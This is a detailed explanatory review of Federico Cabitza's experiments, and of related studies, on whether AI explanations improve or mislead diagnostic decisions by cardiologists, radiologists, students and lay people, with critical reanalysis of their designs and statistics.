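# Federico Cabitza's experiments on whether AI explanations help or mislead, in ECG reading and other tasks

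## What do Cabitza's experiments test, and how is the effect of an explanation measured?

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems that accompany their advice with a reason or an illustration to show why they gave it. A system that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to diagnose heart disease, might propose "atrial fibrillation" and add that the tracing lacks P waves. A system that reads scans might use a coloured overlay, called an activation map, to highlight the parts of the image that most influenced its output. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, studies how such explanations affect the person making the decision. He and colleagues in computing and medicine have run experiments in which cardiologists, radiologists, orthopaedists and others make diagnoses using an AI's advice, with and without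 explanations.

The experiments test whether explanations make AI advice more useful and safer for doctors, as most of the field assumes. Many current AI systems are called black boxes because they learn from data a huge number of statistical rules that nobody wrote and nobody can read through. If such a system explained its advice, the thinking goes, doctors could spot a bad reason and reject the advice that came with it. *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), which Cabitza wrote with five colleagues, also cites European data protection rules that require automated systems to give reasons when their output can have legal effects.

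### An explanation is one more output

Cabitza's objection starts from the definition of an explanation in *Painting the Black Box White* as a "metaoutput", an output that describes or adds to another output. An AI's explanation can be wrong, just as its advice can, since the same kind of system produces both. An explanation can also be ambiguous, irrelevant, or merely a restatement of the advice. The qualities that persuade readers, such as clarity and a reassuring tone, do not depend on the explanation being correct, so a well-made explanation can mislead.

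On this view, adding explanations to a black box paints it white, as the title puts it, but leaves it as opaque as before. The sentence about missing P waves, for example, describes the tracing in terms a cardiologist would use for atrial fibrillation. It may be true of the tracing, but it doesn't reveal how a neural network reached its answer. In Cabitza's ECG experiment, a cardiologist wrote these sentences to read just as an AI's might, and no neural network was involved.

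The evidence that Cabitza and his co-authors cite only partly supports the idea that a model simple enough to inspect would avoid the problems of explanations added afterwards. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who worked with a transparent model seemed better able to predict its behaviour but still failed to catch even its most glaring errors. The argument about metaoutputs proves only that explanations *can* mislead. Experiments are needed to find out how often they do, and whether the harm outweighs the help.

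Cabitza calls the bad outcome the white-box paradox. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021) mention it briefly in *The need to move away from agential-AI*, alongside automation bias, as something that XAI methods can reinforce. For the phenomenon itself, they cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Cabitza's group returned to it in a 2022 study of activation maps on spinal X-rays, and the 2023 papers refer to this earlier work.

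Those later papers use the term in two senses. In the narrow one, the paradox is persuasion: a good-looking explanation talks someone into wrong advice. In the broad one it covers any "null or detrimental effect" of explanations on accuracy. The broad sense is much easier to satisfy. An experiment with a dozen readers will often find no clear effect of anything, and "no benefit found" then counts as an instance of the paradox although nobody has been misled. (The group has a separate name, the XAI halo effect, for the reverse case, in which a bad explanation leads people to reject correct advice.)

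### How the experiments are built

To measure how advice changed a person's judgment, a researcher has to know what the judgment was beforehand. In the human-first protocol, the person studies the case and records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the diagnosis. In the AI-first protocol, the person sees the case and the advice together before giving any diagnosis. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) compared the two protocols in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, using a study of 12 radiologists reading knee scans and the ECG study, which had 44 readers. In the title, the AI is a "ram" when its advice comes before the person's diagnosis and a "hound" when it comes after.

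The studies showed explanations at different points. In the ECG study, readers saw the explanation in a separate last step, after responding to the advice alone. Human-first readers therefore diagnosed each case three times: before the advice, after it and after the explanation. In the knee study, readers saw the activation map together with the advice, on half the scans in each protocol. The ECG design has the advantage of tracking how one reader's diagnosis of a case changes. But it also gives the reader another chance to think, and no group in that study got the extra look without an explanation, so some of the changes at the last step may be unrelated to the explanation's content.

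The AI in these studies is mostly simulated. The researchers prepare the advice and present it as a machine's output, which is called a Wizard of Oz design. This lets them decide in advance how often the advice is wrong and ensures that participants see enough wrong advice to reveal how they react to it. The advice was right in 70% of the ECG cases and 80% of the knee cases. However, prepared errors may not resemble the errors of a working system. Some parts were real. A standard technique called GradCAM generated the knee study's activation maps, and a trained neural network supplied the advice on the spinal X-rays.

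Cabitza and colleagues suspect that writing down a first diagnosis makes doctors more reluctant to change it when the AI disagrees. If so, the human-first protocol causes some of the reluctance it records. The AI-first protocol avoids that problem but doesn't record the doctor's unaided judgment, so nobody can tell whether the doctor followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

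### Reliance patterns and ratios

If a person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the person's final decision are each counted as right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Cabitza's group calls these reliance patterns and links each to a bias or attitude that might explain it.

| First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | What happened | Associated bias or attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
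| Right | Right | Right | Reader and AI agree, correctly | Confirmation bias in later cases |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Reader abandons a correct answer that the AI shares | Extreme aversion to algorithms |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Reader holds firm against wrong advice | Aversion to algorithms |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Reader gives up a correct answer after wrong advice | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct advice puts the reader right | Appreciation of algorithms |
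| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Reader keeps an error despite correct advice | Conservatism bias |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Reader finds the correct answer although the AI is wrong too | Extreme aversion to algorithms |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Reader and AI are wrong, and the error stands | Automation complacency |

The last column is interpretation. A cardiologist who resists wrong advice may simply know how to read an ECG, without being averse to algorithms. The right-or-wrong coding also loses information when readers type a diagnosis in their own words, as they did in the ECG study. Someone who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis is counted in the bottom row, as if they hadn't changed their answer.

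From the counts the group computes ratios. Write R for right and W for wrong, in the order of the first three columns, so that RWR stands for a right judgment that survived wrong advice. The findings turn on these:

- How often a correct first judgment survives wrong advice: RWR / (RWR + RWW). Low values mean automation bias.
- How often correct advice puts a wrong first judgment right: WRR / (WRR + WRW). Low values mean conservatism bias.
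- How often a reader corrects a wrong first judgment although the advice is wrong as well: WWR / (WWR + WWW). Low values mean automation complacency.

Describing a reader takes both of the first two measures, because people can trust an AI too much or too little. Cabitza had evidence of this before the XAI experiments. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone describe a test in which 73 clinicians chose between two diagnoses of the same ECG, one labelled as a senior colleague's and the other as the output of an AI with 96–97% accuracy. Both diagnoses were wrong, and the labels were assigned at random. Of the choices between the two, 57% went to the supposed colleague and 43% to the supposed AI. The group called this "prejudice against the machine", and a measure of excessive trust alone would have missed it.

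An invented example shows how the ratios work and what accuracy alone can miss. A reader judges 100 cases with an AI that is right in 70 of them, first without explanations and then with them. The reader's starting judgments are the same both times.

| Starting position (invented figures) | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader right, AI wrong | 20 | 12 | 9 |
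| Reader wrong, AI right | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 67 |

Without explanations, the reader resists the AI's wrong advice in 12 of 20 cases, a ratio of 0.60. With explanations, this drops to 9 of 20, or 0.45. But the explanations also help the AI correct more of the reader's own errors, 18 of 30 instead of 15. In this set of cases, the three extra corrections happen to offset the three extra errors, so accuracy stays at 67%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect, when they had made the reader more likely to follow the AI's advice.

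Whether the losses and gains cancel out depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the reader keeps the same tendencies but works with a worse AI, so that the first row has 30 cases and the second 20. With explanations, the reader would then lose 4.5 correct decisions on average and gain only 2. This is a reason to report the ratios even when accuracy does not change. But each ratio uses only a small part of the data, which is a weakness. If the AI is wrong on 30% of 20 ECGs, a reader gets wrong advice six times, and the first ratio uses only the cases among those six where the reader was right at first.

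The group also measures how often people change a decision after seeing the system's output. It calls this technology dominance, a concept from 1990s accounting research on professionals and their decision aids. Dominance is positive when the change corrects an error and negative when it creates one. In the invented example, positive changes rise from 15 to 18 and negative ones from 8 to 11. To isolate the effect of the explanation, *Painting the Black Box White* counts only the changes between the decision after the advice and the final one. The measure is easy to read, but it gives a score of zero both to a reader who stubbornly resists the AI and to one who never had cause to disagree with it.

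### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Much research on reliance uses a simpler measure, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. In *Under what influence*, which Cabitza co-wrote, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) explain that this measure is misleading because it ignores the person's first judgment, and so counts as AI influence every case in which the person had already reached the same answer. The paper applies a set of measures to four medical studies, with a stated total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions.

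The clearest case is a study of 274 gastroenterology specialists and trainees who assessed short endoscopy videos. Their final decisions matched the AI's advice 81% of the time, the highest figure of the four studies. They changed 8% of their decisions after seeing the advice, including 7% that they changed to match it, so about 74 of the 81 percentage points came from decisions that already matched before they saw it. In the knee study, agreement was 71%, and 6% of decisions changed. Agreement also doesn't show whether a decision was correct. In the ECG data, 27% of the decisions that matched the advice were wrong.

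The 2026 paper takes all four of its studies from earlier work. The endoscopy study first appeared in 2025, and another is the group's 2022 study of spinal X-rays. The ECG and knee data come from the human-first parts of the experiments in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, and cover 21 of the 44 ECG readers and the same 12 radiologists on 120 of their 240 scans. The paper's results for ECG and knee scans therefore reanalyse the same decisions and are not independent confirmation. The paper gives a total of 330 participants, but its counts for the individual studies add up to 314. The endoscopy study supplies so many of the decisions that the pooled results mostly describe endoscopy. Campagner and colleagues did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and they offer the four studies mainly as illustrations of the method.

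They propose replacing agreement with other measures, including an "influence index", which is the agreement between the person and the AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, both corrected for chance. They also express the two main biases as odds ratios and rename conservatism bias "self-anchoring bias". The automation bias score compares the odds of giving way to wrong advice with the odds of holding firm, and a score well above 1 counts as evidence of the bias. This standard is lenient, since the invented reader without explanations gives up a correct judgment in 8 of 20 encounters with wrong advice but scores only about 0.64, which is no sign of automation bias on this scale. With explanations, the score is about 1.25.

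In the ECG study, less experienced readers had a new self-anchoring score of 0.51 with advice alone and 2.27 with explanations, but the two scores are measured from different starting points, so the difference doesn't establish that explanations made self-anchoring worse. These readers' accuracy rose by 22 percentage points between their first and final diagnoses, so at least 22% of their diagnoses must have changed. Yet the paper reports that 5% changed with explanations, which is possible only if the count begins after the readers had already responded to the advice. By then, the easily persuaded readers had changed their diagnoses, and the remaining errors were those that correct advice had failed to change. The self-anchoring score for these errors would be high even if the explanations had no effect.

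## What happened when cardiologists read ECGs with an AI that explained its advice?

Cabitza's group ran the ECG experiment once and wrote two papers about it. *Painting the Black Box White* covers how much the readers trusted the AI and what they thought of its explanations, while the ECG half of *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* covers accuracy. Neither paper can confirm the other, because both use the same readers and ECGs, and an unrepresentative group of doctors or an odd choice of ECGs would distort both.

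### Twenty tracings and a simulated AI

The 44 readers, 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists, came from the medical school of the University Hospital of Siena. They answered an online questionnaire with 20 ECGs that a cardiologist had picked from ECG Wave-Maven, an online collection that also supplied the correct diagnoses. Five cases were simple, nine were of medium complexity and six were difficult.

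The simulated AI gave the right diagnosis for 14 ECGs and a wrong one for six. The researchers chose this 70% accuracy because similar readers had scored slightly lower on average in an earlier study. The cardiologist who picked the cases also wrote the explanations, but the researchers told participants that the AI had generated them. The full explanation for atrial fibrillation, for example, was "absence of P waves and irregularities in the frequency of the QRS complexes". P waves come from the heart's upper chambers and QRS complexes from the lower ones.

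Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully pertinent. Four of them were for cases of medium difficulty and four were for difficult cases.

The researchers made both the advice and the explanation correct in the first five cases so that readers would not distrust the AI from the start. This also made the AI look better early on than it was, because in the other 15 cases the advice was right nine times and the explanation seven times.

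The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to the human-first group and 23 to the AI-first group. In the last step of each case, readers also rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful the explanation was. At the beginning and end of the questionnaire, they rated their trust in AI systems for reading ECGs.

### What advice and explanations did to accuracy

The papers call the less experienced readers novices and the others experts. The table gives their average accuracy at each step.

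| Readers | Unaided | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| Human-first experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| AI-first novices | Not recorded | 83% | 82% |
| AI-first experts | Not recorded | 82% | 82% |

The margin of error is 8 percentage points for the unaided novices and 3 to 5 points for everyone else. In the human-first group, the advice alone raised the novices' accuracy by 18 points and cut the experts' lead from 21 points to 5. The experts gained 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Cabitza and colleagues warn that they had too few readers for reliable comparisons between novices and experts.

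The explanations then added 4 points for human-first novices and 1 for human-first experts. In a set of 20 ECGs, 4 points is less than one extra correct diagnosis per reader. AI-first readers gained nothing from the explanations.

Across all 44 readers, the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.081, against the usual threshold of 0.05). This is only weak evidence that explanations do nothing, because the effect size was 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1, which Cabitza and colleagues class as medium to large, and a bigger study might have found a small benefit. The accuracy results therefore fit the white-box paradox only in its broad sense, as the absence of a clear benefit, and don't show that explanations made anyone's diagnoses worse overall.

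The results also don't isolate the effect of the explanations. Cabitza and colleagues present separating the advice from the explanation as a new feature of their design, but every reader got an extra look at the tracing along with the explanation, and this may have partly caused the human-first novices' 4-point gain.

### More automation bias, but no loss of accuracy

The clearest sign of harm is in the reliance patterns. After the explanation, human-first readers had abandoned significantly more of their correct first diagnoses for wrong advice (more automation bias). They had also corrected significantly more of their own errors by accepting correct advice (less conservatism bias).

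Such losses and gains can offset each other, as in the invented example earlier, and a rough calculation suggests that few cases are involved. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025) and put the human-first group's unaided accuracy at 54%. If these readers were equally accurate on every ECG, each would have about three correct diagnoses challenged by wrong advice and about six errors that correct advice could fix. Suppose the explanation leads a reader to switch to the AI's diagnosis in one more case of each kind. The reader then loses one of the three or so correct diagnoses at risk and fixes one more of the six or so errors, so total accuracy stays the same.

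On this interpretation, the explanations made readers more likely to follow the AI's advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. If an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more often can easily raise accuracy a little.

The extra look may also account for some of the pull toward the AI's advice. The ratios use the first diagnosis as their baseline, so a reader who rejected the advice at the second step and accepted it at the third would increase the measured automation bias if the AI was wrong, or reduce the measured conservatism bias if it was right, even if the explanation had nothing to do with the change.

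Another of the group's figures suggests far more harm. Cabitza and colleagues write that the AI led to a changed diagnosis in about 15% of ECG cases, and that just under half of these changes ended in a mistake. If so, accuracy could have risen by only a point or two. But in the 2025 reanalysis, the human-first readers' accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A 12-point rise from changes in 15% of cases is possible only if nearly all the changes were improvements, so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

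### Trust, and what readers thought of the explanations

Novices trusted AI significantly more after the 20 cases than before, while experts' trust did not rise significantly. The two groups had started from similar levels, but by the end the novices' trust was significantly higher. Whether readers saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis made no significant difference to their final trust, even though those who saw it first were much more accurate.

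*Painting the Black Box White* conjectures that the explanations were an important reason for the rise in trust, since an AI with 70% accuracy isn't especially impressive. It acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. The five faultless cases at the start may also explain much of the rise.

Readers who found the explanations clear generally also found them appropriate and useful. The correlations between the three ratings were 0.80 to 0.86, so the authors averaged them into a single quality score. Good explanations may have all three qualities. But readers rated wrong explanations about as highly as right ones (an effect size of 0.06), which suggests that the ratings partly reflect a general impression that has little to do with correctness. This fits Cabitza's argument that an explanation's persuasiveness doesn't depend on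 whether it is true.

The design weakens this result in two ways. All the wrong explanations accompanied medium or difficult ECGs, where readers were least able to notice a mistake. The "wrong" group also included explanations that were not fully pertinent, which a reasonable doctor might still find helpful.

The quality score correlated strongly with final trust (0.71) but only weakly, and not significantly, with initial trust (0.27). Cabitza and his colleagues take this to mean that readers judged the explanations on their merits rather than by how much they already liked AI. However, trust that grew during the questionnaire could have raised the later ratings, just as good explanations could have raised trust. Readers also rated right and wrong explanations similarly, which counts against the researchers' interpretation.

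Readers who rated the explanations more highly also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing them, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.52 for changes that corrected an error and 0.39 for changes that introduced one, though the latter was not significant. The p-values suggest that these figures cover only the 21 readers in the human-first group, since they are far too high for a sample of 44. With so few readers, the difference between 0.52 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance, and the data don't show whether higher ratings are linked to more harmful changes.

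These correlations don't show that the perceived quality of the explanations caused the changes, either. Novices rated the explanations significantly higher than experts did. They also made more errors when unaided, so they had more to change. Inexperience alone could therefore produce both the high ratings and the frequent changes.

The results are more reassuring when right and wrong advice are compared. After seeing the explanation, readers changed their diagnoses significantly more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong (an effect size of 0.52). Whether the explanation was right made almost no difference (0.07), although the 2022 preprint of *Painting the Black Box White* reported 0.33; neither effect was significant. Of the four combinations of right and wrong advice and explanation, only right advice with a right explanation produced significantly more changes than the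 others. If the explanations had simply led readers to accept any advice, changes should have been common after wrong advice too. But the cases with right advice and a right explanation included the first five in the questionnaire, and may have been easier in other respects.

### Why did readers do better when they saw the advice first?

The biggest difference in the experiment was between AI-first and human-first readers, and it had nothing to do with explanations. AI-first readers were right 82–83% of the time, while human-first readers reached 67–69% even with both advice and explanation. The effect size was 0.90, which means that a randomly picked AI-first reader would be more accurate than a randomly picked human-first reader about 95% of the time.

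Anyone who copied the AI's advice every time would have scored 70%. The human-first readers scored slightly below that on average, so copying would have been slightly better. The AI-first readers scored 12 points above it. To do that, they must have overruled the AI and found the correct diagnosis in at least two fifths of the 30% of cases where its advice was wrong, and in more if they also rejected some correct advice. Seeing the AI's answer first clearly did not make them follow it passively.

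The AI-first novices did surprisingly well. A novice who accepted all the correct advice, and did as well on the other 30% of cases as the human-first novices did unaided, would score 70 + (0.45 × 30), or about 83.5%. The AI-first novices scored 83%, so by this estimate they rejected almost no correct suggestions and abandoned almost no correct diagnoses. Perhaps seeing a proposed answer, even a wrong one, made them examine the tracing more carefully. Cabitza and colleagues similarly suggest that another interpretation can trigger reflection.

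Alternatively, the AI-first novices may have been better readers to begin with. This can't be checked, because nobody recorded their unaided accuracy. But the researchers assigned readers at random and describe the groups as equivalent in expertise, and chance alone is unlikely to have produced so large a difference. Because the AI-first group recorded no first diagnosis, the findings on automation bias and conservatism bias apply only to the human-first group, which was the less accurate of the two.

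Cabitza and colleagues had not expected this result. Earlier experiments with lay participants, by Green and Chen (2019) and by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), had suggested the opposite. Cabitza's group suggests that doctors may respond differently because they know the task and are used to computerised help, since even cheap ECG machines offer some automatic interpretation.

The group offers two conjectures about the mechanism. The first builds on their suspicion that doctors are reluctant to change a diagnosis once they have written it down. These doctors may also become complacent when the AI agrees with them, whereas doctors who see the advice first may feel challenged to use it well. The second uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, doctors in the human-first protocol first answer by intuition,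 and the later advice does too little to make them reconsider. In the AI-first protocol, the advice replaces that intuition, leaving doctors free to examine the advice deliberately.

The experiment tests neither conjecture. Human-first readers also had to give 60 diagnoses, compared with 40 for the AI-first group, so some may simply have confirmed their earlier answers to get through the questionnaire. The authors list as a limitation that the task was a "serious game" in which the doctors knew they could not harm a patient. In a hospital, a doctor who disagreed with the AI about a dangerous condition might well look at the tracing again.

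Cabitza and colleagues are more cautious about the order of advice in their 2025 paper. They compared several ways of combining doctors and AI in four medical tasks, and the AI-first protocol performed best only for the ECGs. That comparison used the same ECG readings as before, so it doesn't replicate the original result. The group had tried AI-first in only one other task, reading knee scans. There it also beat human-first, but it did worse than a simulated protocol that sends the case to a second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI.

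Cabitza and colleagues found that AI-first readers were more accurate, but they still recommended using the human-first protocol when a hospital first introduces an AI system, and again for short periods at regular intervals. Doctors who always see the AI's answer first may gradually lose the ability to manage without it. The hospital could detect this loss from a record of their unaided judgments, but not from their final diagnoses. The record would also show how often the AI corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them.

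## When do explanations lead people into error?

In the ECG study, explanations drew readers toward wrong advice without making them less accurate overall. The radiologists in the knee MRI experiment from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* seem to have fared worse. When they diagnosed a scan first and then saw the AI's advice, they were less accurate if the advice came with an activation map.

### Activation maps on knee scans

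Cabitza and colleagues recruited the radiologists from hospitals and health centres across Italy. Eight were subspecialists and four were less expert. They judged whether each scan showed a ligament abnormality, another knee abnormality or neither. Every radiologist read 60 scans under each of the four conditions in the table.

| Readers | Unaided | Human-first, advice alone | Human-first, advice and map | AI-first, advice alone | AI-first, advice and map |
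|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less expert | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| More expert | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |

In human-first use, the less expert readers scored 11 points lower with maps than without, a difference of six or seven diagnoses per reader. The more expert readers scored 5 points lower, or three diagnoses. Neither the overall effect of the maps (p = 0.095) nor the difference between any two conditions was statistically significant, though the estimated overall effect was medium to large. With only twelve readers, the study was too small to establish whether the maps affect scores.

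The rise in automation bias among human-first readers was significant. With maps, they also corrected fewer of their mistakes when the AI was also wrong. The AI was wrong on a fifth of the scans. If its errors were spread evenly across the conditions, each of these readers saw about 12 wrong suggestions with maps, and had initially diagnosed nine or ten of those scans correctly.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the maps made readers trust the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. That can't fully explain why the less expert readers ended up at 73%, because a reader who is right 77% of the time and defers more often to an AI that is right 80% of the time should drift toward 80%. Either these readers followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, the scans with maps were harder, or the drop was partly chance. Unaided accuracy on each set of 60 scans would help to decide between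 these explanations, but the published figure pools all the human-first scans.

In AI-first use, the maps made almost no difference to accuracy. As in the ECG study, automation bias could not be measured for these readers. The table also gives reason to doubt that seeing the advice first helps. When the advice came without maps, human-first readers did at least as well as AI-first readers, so the AI-first advantage in the knee data comes entirely from the scans with maps.

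### Right answers with wrong reasons

A bad explanation can also do harm when the advice is right, by making people distrust the advice and reject it. This is called the XAI halo effect, after the tendency to judge a person or thing as a whole by a single trait. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, looked for the effect in logic puzzles.

Cabitza and his colleagues distinguish two faults, either or both of which an explanation can have. It can be incoherent, which means it doesn't fit the advice it accompanies, or irrelevant, which means it doesn't help anyone understand the case. These faults can arise because the part of a system that produces the advice usually works separately from the part that explains it. The experiment used only explanations that fitted the advice but were irrelevant.

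The task in one puzzle was to find the word in a list that didn't belong. The correct answer was "flowers", because all the other words were names of flowers. The mock chatbot gave this answer but explained that the other words were colours. This mistake is easy to miss because words like "rose" and "violet" can name either a flower or a colour.

The participants were 22 students on a master's course in artificial intelligence. Each worked through 19 puzzles in a simulated version of ChatGPT, which gave an answer and an explanation before the student chose from four options. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles, with a correct explanation for seven and a misleading one for six. To build trust, the researchers put nine of the 13 right answers at the start.

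When the chatbot was right, students were less accurate if its explanation was misleading (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen student's score with correct explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen score with misleading ones about 79% of the time. Misleading explanations hurt the weakest quarter of students more than the strongest quarter (p = 0.04). But the researchers seem to have ranked students by their accuracy in this same experiment, in which case falling for misleading explanations would have helped put a student in the weakest quarter. Each quarter also contained only five or six people.

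The students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = 0.086). Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students were satisfied with the misleading explanations and unaware that they "had followed a wrong suggestion".

This doesn't fit the design, because the chatbot's answers were right, and a student who copied them would have solved all 13 puzzles, however bad the explanations were. Every mistake therefore came from a student who departed from the chatbot's answer, which could happen in at least two ways. Suppose the list of flowers had included "daisy". One student might notice that daisy isn't a colour, decide that the chatbot was confused and pick something else. Another might accept that the puzzle was about colours and pick "daisy" as the word that broke the rule. The second student trusted the explanation too much, and over the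 answer it was meant to support. Only the first shows the halo effect as the group defines it.

The confidence ratings can't distinguish these two students, since both might feel sure of their final answer. A record of each student's judgment before seeing the advice would help. The paper reports more conservatism bias with misleading explanations, which would suggest that students stuck to their own answers. But its description of the procedure mentions only one answer per puzzle, given after the advice, so it's unclear what first judgments that result is based on.

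The two conditions also used different puzzles. According to Cabitza and colleagues, the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which should have made the effect look smaller, so the true effect may be larger. The order of the puzzles is a bigger worry, because the chatbot's six wrong answers all came after it had opened with nine right ones. If misleading explanations were more common later, students may have seen them when they already had reason to doubt the chatbot.

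The experiment also had no condition without explanations. Misleading explanations may have pulled accuracy down, or correct ones may have pushed it up.

### Are wrong explanations worse than none?

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues included the missing comparison in *Don't be Fooled* (2024). They asked 160 people in the United States, recruited online, to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six images alone, then 12 with the help their group was given, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write explanations that either matched the advice or didn't, for example by describing an Art Nouveau building in terms that apply to Art Deco. Unlike those in the puzzles, the wrong explanations here didn't fit the advice.

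| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

With the AI's help, people who got wrong explanations did significantly worse than people who got correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly worse than people who got none (p = 0.293). As in the puzzles, every mistake made with the AI's help was a rejection of correct advice. Wrong explanations raised the rejection rate from about 12% to 14%, less than a quarter of an image per person. Any halo effect here was small, and the larger difference came from the benefit of correct explanations.

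Spitzer and colleagues also argue that wrong explanations harm learning. In the final unaided test, the difference between people who had been given correct explanations and those given wrong ones had a p-value of 0.085, which they count as significant because they use a threshold of 0.1. The comparison with advice alone again showed no clear difference. Their best evidence is that people given wrong explanations later described the three styles less accurately, as scored by a language model, than people given advice alone (p = 0.046). But their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of people who had no AI.

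### Written explanations and skin disease

A much larger experiment tested whether explanations make people follow an AI when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from a trained AI model that was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some people also saw an activation map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

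| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and activation map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they did statistically significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = 0.035). In one case, the model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the written explanation described how its two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person would have little reason to doubt the explanation.

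The group with written explanations still improved the most overall, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would lower overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

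The same researchers tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image. When the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported for MIT's news office that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians and that they did best with a prediction and no explanation. The preprint's results don't support either claim very well. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis improved by 8.1 points less with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268).

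The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice is also hard to interpret, because they had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was wrong in about 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. If the physicians were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, wrong advice could have overturned a correct diagnosis in only about 0.3 cases per physician on average.

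Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of students than physicians were "deferential" (p = 0.037). This is a fairer comparison than the one between physicians and lay people, who did different tasks. But the researchers counted participants as deferential if they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. A student who rejected the AI's diagnosis and typed a different wrong one would also count as deferential, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill.

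The study also tested the order of advice, with a different result from Cabitza's ECG experiment. Some participants saw the AI's advice from the start and then reconsidered their answers with the advice hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who answered first and then saw the advice.

### Clinicians reading X-rays and scans

In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with activation maps. They tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, that was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

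Accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants also liked the text better, ranking maps last on average. They thought the AI was less accurate with maps than with text, although the researchers had made all the versions equally accurate.

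Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, so Kayser and colleagues could distinguish bad explanations from bad advice. When a wrong suggestion came with a largely accurate text description of the X-ray, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. Maps did harm when their quality didn't match the advice. This happened when a good map came with a wrong suggestion, or when a poor map came with a right one, and a halo effect would appear in the poor-map case. Across both kinds of mismatch, accuracy fell 4.9 points below the level without explanations.

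When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. The two often match in practice, since the model's wrong suggestions generally came with less accurate explanations. The researchers chose cases to get a more even spread of quality, so an unselected set might have made explanations look more helpful.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from an experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each radiologist 20 cases with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible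 diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040).

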